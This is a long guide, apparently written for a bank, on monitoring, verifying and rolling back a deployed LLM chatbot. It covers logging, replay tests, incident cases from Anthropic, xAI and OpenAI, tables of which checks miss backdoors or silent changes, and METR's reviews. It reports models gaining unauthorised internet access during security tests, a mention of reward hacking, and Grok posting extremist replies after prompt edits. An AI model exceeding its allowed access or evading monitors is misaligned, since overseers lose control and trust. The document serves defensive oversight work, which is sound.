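The live comparison depends on good records. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that monitoring lacks trusted standards and that logs are scattered across different parts of a system. A request to the bank's chatbot may pass through a web server, a document search, a filter and the model's API. All four should record the same request number so that the team can reconstruct the steps.

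The log must record both the model the bank requested and the model that answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer. Evaluators who overlooked those events would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

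The bank could keep four kinds of record. The periods are examples, and its lawyers would have to set the real ones.

| Record | Contents | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical data | Time, provider, region, model requested and model that answered, settings, versions of the system prompt and document index, token counts, tool names, filter decisions, errors | 2 years |
| Full text | Messages, retrieved passages, tool inputs and results | 30 days |
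| Replay set | A few hundred requests with personal details removed | Until the approval expires |
| Incident file | Everything connected with a complaint or alarm | Until the case closes |

Keeping the technical data separate from the text matters because customers type account numbers into chatbots and describe their money troubles. Most monitoring needs only the technical data, so few people need access to the text. However, Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even technical data such as timestamps and details of activity may be enough to identify a user. Replacing account numbers with ordinary hashes is weak protection, since an intruder can hash every possible number and look for matches. A keyed hash, which also requires a secret, prevents this as long as the secret is stored elsewhere.

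Thirty days may be too short a time to keep conversations, because some problems surface later. If a customer complains in September about an answer from June, the technical data will show which model and prompt version produced it, but the text of the answer will be gone. The bank has to weigh that loss against the risk of holding three months of private conversations.

### Telling a changed model from changed users

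The bank may not learn whether an answer was right until a dispute is settled weeks later, so it needs measures that reveal problems sooner. None of these measures can identify the cause on its own.

| Measure | How a changed system can move it | How changed users can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | New safety training or a stricter filter | More questions outside the permitted use |
| Answer length | A new version, template or token limit | More complicated questions |
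| Errors and cut-off answers | A new engine or a fault at the provider | Longer pasted documents |
| Tool choice | A new model or reworded tool descriptions | Different tasks |
| Transfers to staff | Worse answers | A fee increase that annoys customers |

With 20,000 requests a day and a refusal rate near 3%, chance moves the daily rate by about 0.1 percentage points, so almost any shift in what customers ask will be statistically significant. The team should base its alarm limits on the variation over several normal weeks, including paydays and holidays.

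Sorting requests by topic can explain many shifts in the refusal rate. Suppose that in March 90% of requests were about fees, with 1% refused, and 10% were about investments, with 20% refused. The overall rate was 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. In June, investments make up 20% of requests. At March's refusal rates, the overall rate would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%. The new mix of topics is enough to explain a June rate of 4.8%, but if the bank observes 7%, something else has changed too.

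Replaying fixed inputs is a more direct test. Every night the bank can send the same 200 requests through the live system several times and compare the answers with the March record. Customers cannot affect these requests, so a lasting shift in the answers suggests that the system has changed. Any tools the system uses must connect to test copies during the replay, or it might open real disputes.

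| | Replay unchanged | Replay changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Live measures unchanged** | No sign of a change | The system has probably changed; rerun the full suite |
| **Live measures changed** | Users have probably changed | The system has probably changed, and users may have too |

The lower-left result needs careful interpretation, because a fault may affect only new topics or a few servers. If the March version is still available, the team can send it a sample of June's requests and compare its answers with the ones customers received. The statistical change detectors for APIs can run alongside this replay, and they respond to smaller changes.

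### What NIST's proof says about fixed safeguards

In June 2026 NIST publicised a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. The agency said it shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, and presented it as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

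Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that blocks certain prompts and a checker, which is a program that accepts only valid proofs of true statements. The argument goes like this:

1. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one gives a longer prompt that the policy also blocks.
2. Pick a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many blocked prompts *x*, it is true that every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits.
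3. Suppose the checker could verify this for some *x*. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. The search program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to store *n*, which takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits but prints an *x* that no program so short can print.
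5. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the statement for any *x*, although it is true for infinitely many.

The proof assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power, and treats every safeguard as a computation. A second version covers models that accept prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, so a checker makes no mistake by not verifying it.

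The larger problem is that the statement concerns how short a program can print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and *x* is a prompt that the policy already blocks. In a single sentence, Vassilev moves from this to the claim that any policy can be evaded. That doesn't follow, since a filter that blocks every prompt is finite and nothing gets past it. A more practical counterexample is a chatbot that accepts only 50 approved questions. The conclusion needs the further premise that the system must accept open-ended language whose meaning no filter can always judge. That premise is plausible, and Vassilev gives examples of attacks hidden in poetry, role play and ambiguous sentences. The paper also cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. That result gives the bank better evidence than the theorem does that its guardrails will sometimes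 fail.

NIST recommends having teams look for new attacks before criminals do, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover. Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The theorem doesn't show that updating achieves this, because the updated guardrails are also finite, so the theorem applies to them too. The paper says only that adding known attacks to the policy "may be effective".

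The case for updating depends instead on attackers reusing known methods and on new ones being hard to find. The bank can test both by running last year's attacks before and after each update and recording how long its own testers need to find a new one. If that time doesn't grow, the updates are stopping old attacks without making new ones much harder to find. Each update also changes the approved system and may block legitimate customers, so the bank has to rerun the harmless requests that resemble attacks along with the attacks themselves.

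Limiting the damage has the firmest support of the three, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a bad prompt. The bank's chatbot has no access to accounts, so an attacker who gets past every guardrail still can't use it to move money.

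## Investigating a failed check

An alarm means something may differ from the approved baseline, and the bank has to respond while customers are still using the chatbot. It should agree on the order of its response steps in advance, because restarting the server, a natural first reaction, can destroy evidence.

### The order of work

1. Repeat the test. For a failed hash, read the file again and recompute the hash. For a statistical test, collect new answers, since some alarms occur by chance. If customers may be at risk, limit use first.
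2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the files, system prompt, settings, logs and raw answers to storage that the people who run the chatbot can't edit. Suspend automatic deletion, because the bank normally keeps conversations for only 30 days. If tampering is possible, disconnect the server but leave it switched on, since an altered model may exist only in its memory.
3. Limit use in proportion to the risk. If logprobs have shifted but test results are normal, closer monitoring is enough. If the chatbot misquotes fees, staff can take over fee questions. Harmful answers or an unexplained change to a file justify switching the chatbot off.
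4. Locate the component that changed.
5. Judge the effect on customers.
6. Restore the approved version, or put the new one through the retest or approval that its class of change requires.
7. Notify those entitled to know. Some legal deadlines start when the bank learns of the problem, so its lawyers should hear about it on the first day.

Evidence can disappear quickly. When the chatbot Grok began posting replies about South African politics in May 2025, someone deleted many of those replies within hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

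The logs help the bank estimate how many customers a fault affected. Suppose the chatbot gave 2,400 answers about overdraft fees during the fault, and staff find ten wrong amounts in a random sample of 200. The error rate is probably between 2.7% and 9%, so about 65 to 215 customers received a wrong amount. The bank should then check all 2,400 answers, because it has to correct each error.

### Finding the component that changed

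The pattern of an alarm suggests where to look first.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A hash fails | Damaged copy, unrecorded update, tampering | Compare the file with the approved copy and look for its new hash in the deployment records. A cut-off file suggests damage, and a hash from a planned release suggests an unrecorded update. Treat anything else as tampering |
| Logprobs shift, but task results don't | New engine, driver or processor; new quantisation; light fine-tuning | Run the current weights on the approved software and processor. If March's logprobs return, the weights are not the cause. With a closed API, only the provider can do this |
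| Only one region shifts | Faulty routing, different hardware or settings, gradual rollout | Send the same requests to two regions at once, in many new sessions. If only some sessions differ, suspect routing or a few servers. If all differ, suspect the region's hardware or settings. A rollout should reach other regions within days |
| Tone or topics suddenly change | Edited prompt or template, different retrieved documents, new model | Send the current model the complete text that it would have received in March. If the old tone returns, the prompt, template or documents changed. If not, suspect the model |
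| Accuracy falls | Changed grader, faulty document search, lower limits on reasoning or length, new model | Regrade the stored March answers. If their score is unchanged, rerun the questions with March's documents and settings. If accuracy recovers, bring back the current ones one at a time. If not, suspect the model |

If the bank has made 16 changes since its last good test, it needs only four tests to find the faulty one. It starts by testing the version that followed the eighth change, then keeps halving the list. This works only if a single change caused the fault and the test reliably reproduces it.

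An investigation may also find several small faults rather than one large one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI engineers investigated complaints about Codex, the company's coding agent. They first removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn pieces of code on or off, to narrow the possible causes. Then they ran tests on each type of hardware and compared the tokens that reached the model under different versions of the API.

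Some older hardware performed slightly worse and was removed. A bug in how the software restricted token choice had made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The API had also begun adding two newline characters to requests, which turned out to be harmless. The bank should record harmless differences too, so the next investigator doesn't have to rule them out again.

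### Anthropic's faults in 2025

Anthropic took a month to begin fixing a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, even though it had full access to its own systems. The error was the first of three overlapping faults. According to Anthropic, it began on 5 August, and a traffic change on 29 August made it much worse. At its peak, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

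Two more faults followed in late August. One was the setting that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other involved the compiler that prepares Anthropic's code for Google's TPU chips. To pick each token, the software used a fast, approximate search for the most probable candidates, and this search sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had solved the underlying problem.

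This bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. An engineer who switched on those tools to study it could therefore have made it disappear.

Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and an initial release to a small group. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Rare faults also barely change an average score. If the wrong servers had handled 0.8% of requests and every answer from them had been wrong, a test score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, which is within the 1.4-point margin for a single run of the bank's 500-question test.

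User complaints didn't point to a single cause, because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, at different rates. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the other two changes and switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens. It developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters. The bank could easily do the same by counting letters from other alphabets in live answers.

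The company never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. If rolling back is easy and safe, the bank can do the same and look for the cause afterwards.

### Altered prompts in Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to people who mention it in posts on the social network X. In February 2025 it briefly censored some sources, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Early on 14 May, somebody changed the system prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement acknowledging that the change circumvented the company's review process.

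The third incident began late on 7 July, when an update to code that runs before the model added a set of old instructions to the prompt. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the bot that afternoon, 16 hours after the update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced the behaviour to three instructions using ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what each one does. One was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts.

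Checking the weights would not have revealed the May or July changes. In its July statement, reposted in *Groks instructies*, xAI attributed the fault to code outside the language model and said that no other service using a Grok model was affected. Checking a hash of the stored system prompt could have caught an edit like the one in May, but it might have missed the July fault because the code added the instructions while assembling the prompt. The bank should therefore log the complete text that reaches the model and check every part that should be the same for every customer.

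After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor its answers around the clock. The July fault came less than two months later, through a code update instead of a direct edit to the prompt. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the instructions xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. He recommends publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

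xAI responded to the July fault by deleting the instructions, testing Grok on simulations of the posts that had triggered the bad replies, and adding monitoring and pre-release checks. It is less clear what came of the May promises. Questions to the company published by Senator Hickenlooper's office include which checks it had actually put in place.

### Claude Code in 2026

In early 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

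| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Answers seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| System prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The API was unaffected, so a customer testing only the API would have found nothing wrong. The shorter-answers instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the problem by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Repeating the original tests would probably not have helped, because they didn't cover the kind of task that suffered.

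The deletion bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers have. It also said it will test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and will gradually release changes that might make the model less capable, with time to watch for problems.

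### Restoring an earlier version

To go back to the March version, the bank needs the stored weights, tokenizer, template, engine, settings and system prompt, along with tools and a document index that work with them. If the bank has since added a tool that opens disputes, it should switch that tool off, because the March prompt has no instructions for using it, and restore the components it tested together. If a single prompt edit caused the fault, undoing that edit may be enough.

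If an old engine has a security flaw that the bank has since patched, the team should run the March model on the patched engine and retest it. If the cause was tampering, the team also has to rebuild the server and replace its passwords and keys, or the intruder can make the same change again.

After any rollback, the team should verify the hashes, rerun the stored prompts and a short safety test, and repeat the requests that exposed the fault. It should rehearse the rollback and these checks at least once before a real incident, to catch problems such as a deleted container image.

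With a closed model, the bank can return to the earlier version only if the provider still serves it. The notice customers get before a model is withdrawn varies widely. GitHub (2026) announced about five weeks ahead that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4 from its coding assistant, Copilot. For a fast version of Opus 4.6, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) gave eleven days' notice.

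Sometimes a model becomes unavailable without notice. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* reports that Fable 5 returned to Copilot 19 days later.

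If the earlier version is gone, the bank has four options:

- Use the same model through another platform. This helps when the fault is in the hosting, and two of Anthropic's three faults in 2025 never reached outside platforms. It doesn't help with a withdrawal, since Amazon also cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- Switch to a model from another developer that the bank has already approved. Tech Trenches recommends keeping one ready, but the bank has to pay for a second contract and maintain prompts and tests for both models.
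- Approve the version that is still available, perhaps for fewer tasks. If it passes the fee questions but fails on disputes, staff can handle the disputes.
- Switch the chatbot off and send all customers to staff.

Many companies use a gateway, a program that sends requests to another provider when the first one returns errors. It won't switch providers when an answer is valid but worse than usual, so the bank's own tests have to trigger the switch. The gateway also holds every provider's API keys. On 21 October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a popular gateway, that stole such keys.

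### Telling those affected

On the first day, the bank should tell the person who approved the model and the owners of any systems that use its output. It should also send the provider examples of bad answers with their times and request numbers. At OpenAI, a better feedback tool let the Codex engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it.

Reporting duties to regulators depend on the country and the kind of incident, and some deadlines are only hours away. The bank's lawyers should list these duties before anything goes wrong. Customers who received a wrong answer need the correct one and an explanation of how to reverse any decision they based on the wrong one.

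A provider's first notice may give few details. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) initially listed three affected parts of the API but gave no symptoms, cause or start time. Later notices may also add affected models. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 in an update on 12 September, and the full explanation followed five days later. The bank should therefore run its own tests as soon as a notice appears, even if the notice doesn't mention its model.

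A company that waits for a full explanation before telling customers can lose their trust. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code users cancelled their subscriptions and felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints before it published its findings. The bank's first message can simply describe what customers may have noticed, what they should do now and when they will hear more.

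## Combining the checks for each kind of deployment

The bank can't run every check on every model, so it needs to know which threats each check covers. In the two tables below, "prevents" means customers get no answers from the faulty system, provided a failed check stops the server or the request. "Detects" means the check nearly always reveals the problem when somebody runs it. "Blind" means the check can't reveal the problem, however well the team runs it. Both tables assume the bank has the access each check needs.

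The checks in the first table compare components with a record. Attestation here means that a client program reads a report covering the weights and sends requests only to a server with the expected measurements.

| Threat | Signature | Rebuild | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced file | Prevents: the hash no longer matches the manifest | Sometimes detects: covers only converted files, and only if the team repeats it | Prevents: the measurements change |
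| Unfaithful conversion | Blind: the converter can sign the altered file | Prevents: the bank accepts only an exact match | Blind: it correctly reports the altered file |
| Harmful fine-tune | Blind: the contractor's signature is valid | Blind: it repeats the conversion, not the training | Blind: it identifies the weights, not what they learned |
| Silent provider change | Blind: the bank can't hash the provider's copy | Blind: the provider may not be using the rebuilt file | Prevents: the new version has different measurements |
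| Partial substitution | Blind: the approved file is still in place | Blind: the approved file still matches | Prevents: only the attested server can decrypt a request |
| Altered system prompt | Sometimes detects: misses text that code adds later | Blind: covers only the model's files | Sometimes detects: the prompt has to be among the measured items |
| Corruption in memory | Blind: the file on disk is intact | Blind: the file on disk is intact | Blind: the measurements date from start-up |
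| Backdoor present at approval | Blind: the file hasn't changed | Blind: the rebuilt file has the backdoor too | Blind: the server runs exactly what the bank approved |

The second table covers checks on the model's answers and internals. An outside test is either change detection or a comparison with a reference model. Live monitoring includes the nightly replay of fixed requests.

| Threat | Outside test | Internal inspection | Behavioural test | Live monitoring |
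|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced file | Sometimes detects: may miss a template with a trigger | Sometimes detects: covers weights, not templates | Sometimes detects: test answers have to change | Sometimes detects: many live answers have to change |
| Unfaithful conversion | Sometimes detects: small edits resemble normal quantisation | Sometimes detects: small edits resemble rounding | Sometimes detects: the edit has to affect a test question | Sometimes detects: customers may report bad answers |
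| Harmful fine-tune | Blind: the model is supposed to differ from the original | Sometimes detects: may miss a rare trigger | Sometimes detects: finds harm that the tests cover | Sometimes detects: finds common harm after customers meet it |
| Silent provider change | Sometimes detects: small changes can escape | Blind: the bank can't see the provider's weights | Sometimes detects: the change may not affect the tests | Sometimes detects: the replay catches larger changes |
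| Partial substitution | Sometimes detects: a similar substitute can pass | Blind: the bank can't see the provider's weights | Sometimes detects: a small share barely moves the score | Sometimes detects: the provider may report the wrong model name |
| Altered system prompt | Sometimes detects: test requests have to include the prompt | Blind: the weights haven't changed | Sometimes detects: the tests may not cover the edited instruction | Detects: the log holds the full text sent, apart from the provider's additions |
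| Corruption in memory | Sometimes detects: the request has to reach the faulty server | Sometimes detects: the team has to rehash the weights in memory | Sometimes detects: the damage has to affect a test answer | Sometimes detects: one server may produce errors or gibberish |
| Backdoor present at approval | Blind: the reference answers come from the same model | Sometimes detects: scanners find only some kinds | Sometimes detects: a test has to contain the trigger | Sometimes detects: somebody has to use the trigger |

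No check in either table reliably catches a harmful fine-tune, corruption in memory or a backdoor present at approval. Attestation is the only strong defence against a silent provider change or partial substitution. None of the four large API services in Ansari's survey offered it in May 2026, so their customers have to combine several weaker checks.

### When two checks miss the same cases

Combining weak checks helps less than their separate scores suggest when the checks tend to miss the same changes. Suppose an outside test misses 10% of changes and a behavioural test misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both tests miss 10% × 20%, or 2%, of changes. But if the behavioural test misses every change that the outside test misses, the two together miss 10%, the same as the outside test alone.

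The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(outside test misses) × P(behavioural test misses, given that the outside test missed).

Independence means that the last term stays at 20%. If it is 50%, the two tests together miss 5%.

Checks often share a weakness. If the bank sends both tests from one account in one region, both will miss a fault confined to another region. The bank may also take its expected measurements for attestation from the same signed manifest that the signature check uses, in which case an intruder who steals the signing key could defeat both checks. An attacker who knows all the checks will look for a change that none of them catches, so the 2% figure is least credible for deliberate tampering.

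Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search with this kind of weakness. The company was looking for security tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. It searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. A fourth was in another set of transcripts with internet access that the company had overlooked, so searching the same 141,000 again would not have found it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

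The bank can measure the overlap by making deliberate changes to a test copy of its chatbot and running every check on each one. Suppose it makes 50 changes. The outside test misses five, the behavioural test misses ten, and four changes escape both. The joint miss rate is 8%, whereas multiplying the two tests' separate miss rates would give 2%. With only 50 changes, the true joint rate could be from about 2% to 19%, but the team can still use the four missed changes to decide what kind of test to add.

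If the bank acts when either test raises an alarm, the false positive rates can add up, so two tests at 1% each may give nearly 2%. If it acts only when both tests raise one, it gets fewer false alarms but misses between 20% and 30% of changes.

### One bank, three deployments

Suppose the bank compares three ways to run its fee chatbot: the 8-bit model on its own servers, an open-weight model at a hosting company, and a closed model through the developer's API. The table gives a reasonable minimum set of checks for each. The staff time is a rough estimate that assumes the bank has already written its test questions.

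| Check | Owner | Self-hosted | Open-weight model at a provider | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest of all files | Platform team | Every start | Ask the provider | Not possible |
| Repeat of the conversion | Security team | Once per version | Ask for the conversion record | Not possible |
| Attestation covering the weights | Security team | Every start, if the bank rents the server | Every connection, if offered | Every connection, if offered |
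| Backdoor scan | Model risk team | Once per version | Once per version, on the published weights | Not possible |
| Comparison with a reference | Model risk team | Not needed | Before use, then monthly | Only when buying through a reseller |
| Change detection | Operations team | Not needed | Hourly | Daily |
| Approval tests | Model risk team | Quarterly and after changes | Monthly and after changes | Monthly and after changes |
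| Replay and live measures | Operations team | Nightly | Nightly | Nightly |
| Staff time in the first year | | 44 days | 39 days | 34 days |

For the closed model, the approval suite has 1,250 questions without the tool-use cases. Running it five times a month takes 75,000 requests a year, and replaying 200 requests three times a night takes another 219,000. If each request uses 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and the provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, the requests cost about $1,000 a year. A reasoning model would cost more. Staff time costs far more than the requests, between $34,000 and $44,000 at $1,000 a day.

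The self-hosted model takes the most work to check, but it needs fewer repeat tests because the manifest already rules out most changes to its files. The main remaining risk is that somebody planted a backdoor before the publisher signed the weights.

If the hosted model's provider offers attestation, the bank mainly has to worry about someone with physical access to the servers. Without attestation, the bank has to rely on statistical comparisons, which cost little in API charges but sometimes fail to distinguish the claimed model from its previous release.

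A customer of the closed model can't tell which weights produced an answer, and can detect only changes that show up in its tests. Cryptographic proofs could eventually remove some of this doubt, but Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, too few for a long conversation about a disputed payment. For this deployment, the bank should spend some of its time testing a second approved model that it can switch to.

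How often a check runs can matter as much as which check is used. In a column for SC Media, Sravish Sridhar argues that passing a test last quarter is no evidence that a control works today. Sridhar runs TrustCloud, which sells compliance software, but the arithmetic supports frequent checks. If a fault starts at a random time and each test has a 50% chance of catching it, it goes undetected for an average of one and a half test intervals, or 45 days with a monthly test. If the chatbot gives 20,000 answers a day and the fault makes 1% of them wrong, customers receive about 9,000 wrong answers before the bank notices. An equally good nightly test would reduce this to about 300.

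The calculation assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the fault. A nightly replay of the same 200 requests may miss a fault every night because none of the requests triggers it. The bank should therefore replace some of the requests regularly and keep the rest for comparison with March.

### What to ask a supplier

The bank should ask suppliers for statements specific enough to be proved false, such as "this endpoint has served revision 4e1b at 8-bit precision since 3 March", rather than "we take model integrity seriously". Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. A customer has some power to change this when it negotiates a contract.

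| Evidence to request | Weak answer |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, precision, engine and default settings | "We run the latest Qwen" |
| Log of a test in which an altered file stopped the server | "All our models are scanned" |
| Attestation report that covers the weights, with expected values the bank can reproduce | A verification badge on a website |
| Record of the conversion, complete enough to repeat it | "We use industry-standard quantisation" |
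| Test results with the configuration, the number of runs and the uncertainty | A single score on a public benchmark |
| Dated list of changes in the past year, including faults | "We tell customers about major changes" |
| Logs showing that safeguards ran throughout the year | A certificate from an annual audit |
| List of roles that can change the weights or prompt, and who reviews changes | "Access is limited to authorised staff" |
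| Full text of any outside review, with its scope and redactions | A favourable quotation from the reviewer |

If another model graded the supplier's tests, the bank should also ask how often the model's grades agreed with those of human experts. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends this check for safety evaluations.

Year-round logs are worth requesting because safeguards can lapse without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety classifier. The disclosure changed the company's past assessment of chemical and biological risks. Daily counts of the requests the classifier examined would probably have revealed the gap, but an audit certificate might not have.

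A supplier may refuse to share evidence that would help competitors or attackers. It can still show that evidence to an outside reviewer and let the reviewer publish a conclusion. The conclusion's value to the bank depends on what the reviewer saw and was allowed to report.

### What an outside reviewer can confirm

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published two sets of findings about Anthropic in autumn 2026. The findings concern catastrophic risks, not whether a customer's endpoint serves the approved model, but they show what a reviewer who can see non-public evidence can add.

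Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The argument combines several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that existing safeguards would probably limit the harm from known problems. The report also concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

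In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used the internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

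The non-public material affected their judgement. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's account. They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusion, but they couldn't search the underlying records for evidence the report had left out. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company redacted nothing, and its comments didn't change their conclusions.

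METR had much wider access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR concluded that the public risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

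Outsiders can check less of this second set of findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say when a redaction mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A bank that commissions a review of a supplier should ask for the reviewer to have the same right. It should also ask the reviewer to list public and non-public evidence separately, as METR (2026) did in an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6.

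Security specialists disagree about how much assurance such reviews give. Anthropic has since offered six METR researchers access similar to that of its employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the offer as the kind of oversight people have been asking for, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because reading the internal documents alone would take up most of their time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that the access remains at Anthropic's discretion. METR takes no payment for its reviews, but it accepts model access and free usage from the companies it evaluates.

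A good outside review gives the bank reason to trust a supplier's general practices more. It doesn't replace any test in the deployment table, because METR didn't check which model answers the bank's requests.

### Access limits or verification first

Security teams also disagree about whether to spend first on verifying the model or on limiting what any model can do. Tim Hudson, president of OpenSSL Corporation, puts limits first. *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls* (Tarre, 2026) quotes his list of remedies, which includes giving each system only the permissions it needs, restricting its outgoing connections, capping how fast it can act and keeping logs that people can verify afterwards. Hudson was arguing against rules about who may possess a model's weights, not against checking the weights, but his reasoning also applies to this choice.

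The best argument for access limits is that they work even when nobody has noticed a problem. A chatbot without access to customers' accounts can't empty them, even if a backdoor, a cleverly worded message or a faulty update changes its behavior. Limits therefore help against threats for which the coverage tables rate every check "sometimes detects" or "blind".

People who favor verifying the model first reply that a bad model can do harm through the access it legitimately needs. In *When AI Models Become the Supply Chain Attack*, Mehta (2026) warns that poisoned models and compromised updates can undermine a trusted AI system from the inside. If somebody alters a loan model to reject certain applicants, it still acts within its permissions. The fee chatbot can misquote a fee without accessing an account.

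Containment can fail as well. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the company had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted it should not have relied on a single layer of defence. The company now also blocks suspicious actions in real time and expects outside evaluators to check the isolation before they start a test. Testing the network connection would have prevented these incidents, but verifying the weights would not have.

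The two approaches can work together. Suppose a later version of the bank's chatbot can pay 2,000 refunds a day of up to $200 each, so a fault could cost up to $400,000 a day. Genuine refunds total about $8,000 a day, so the bank could cap the daily total at $10,000.

| Protection | Time until the bank notices | Largest possible payout |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cap only | 30 days | $300,000 |
| Fast detection only | 1 day | $400,000 |
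| Both | 1 day | $10,000 |

The bank should set the cap before it gives this version of the chatbot access to payments, because setting it takes little work and doesn't depend on how good any detector is. The current fee chatbot has no access to accounts or tools, so further restrictions would help little, and the bank should put any additional money into checking the chatbot's answers first.

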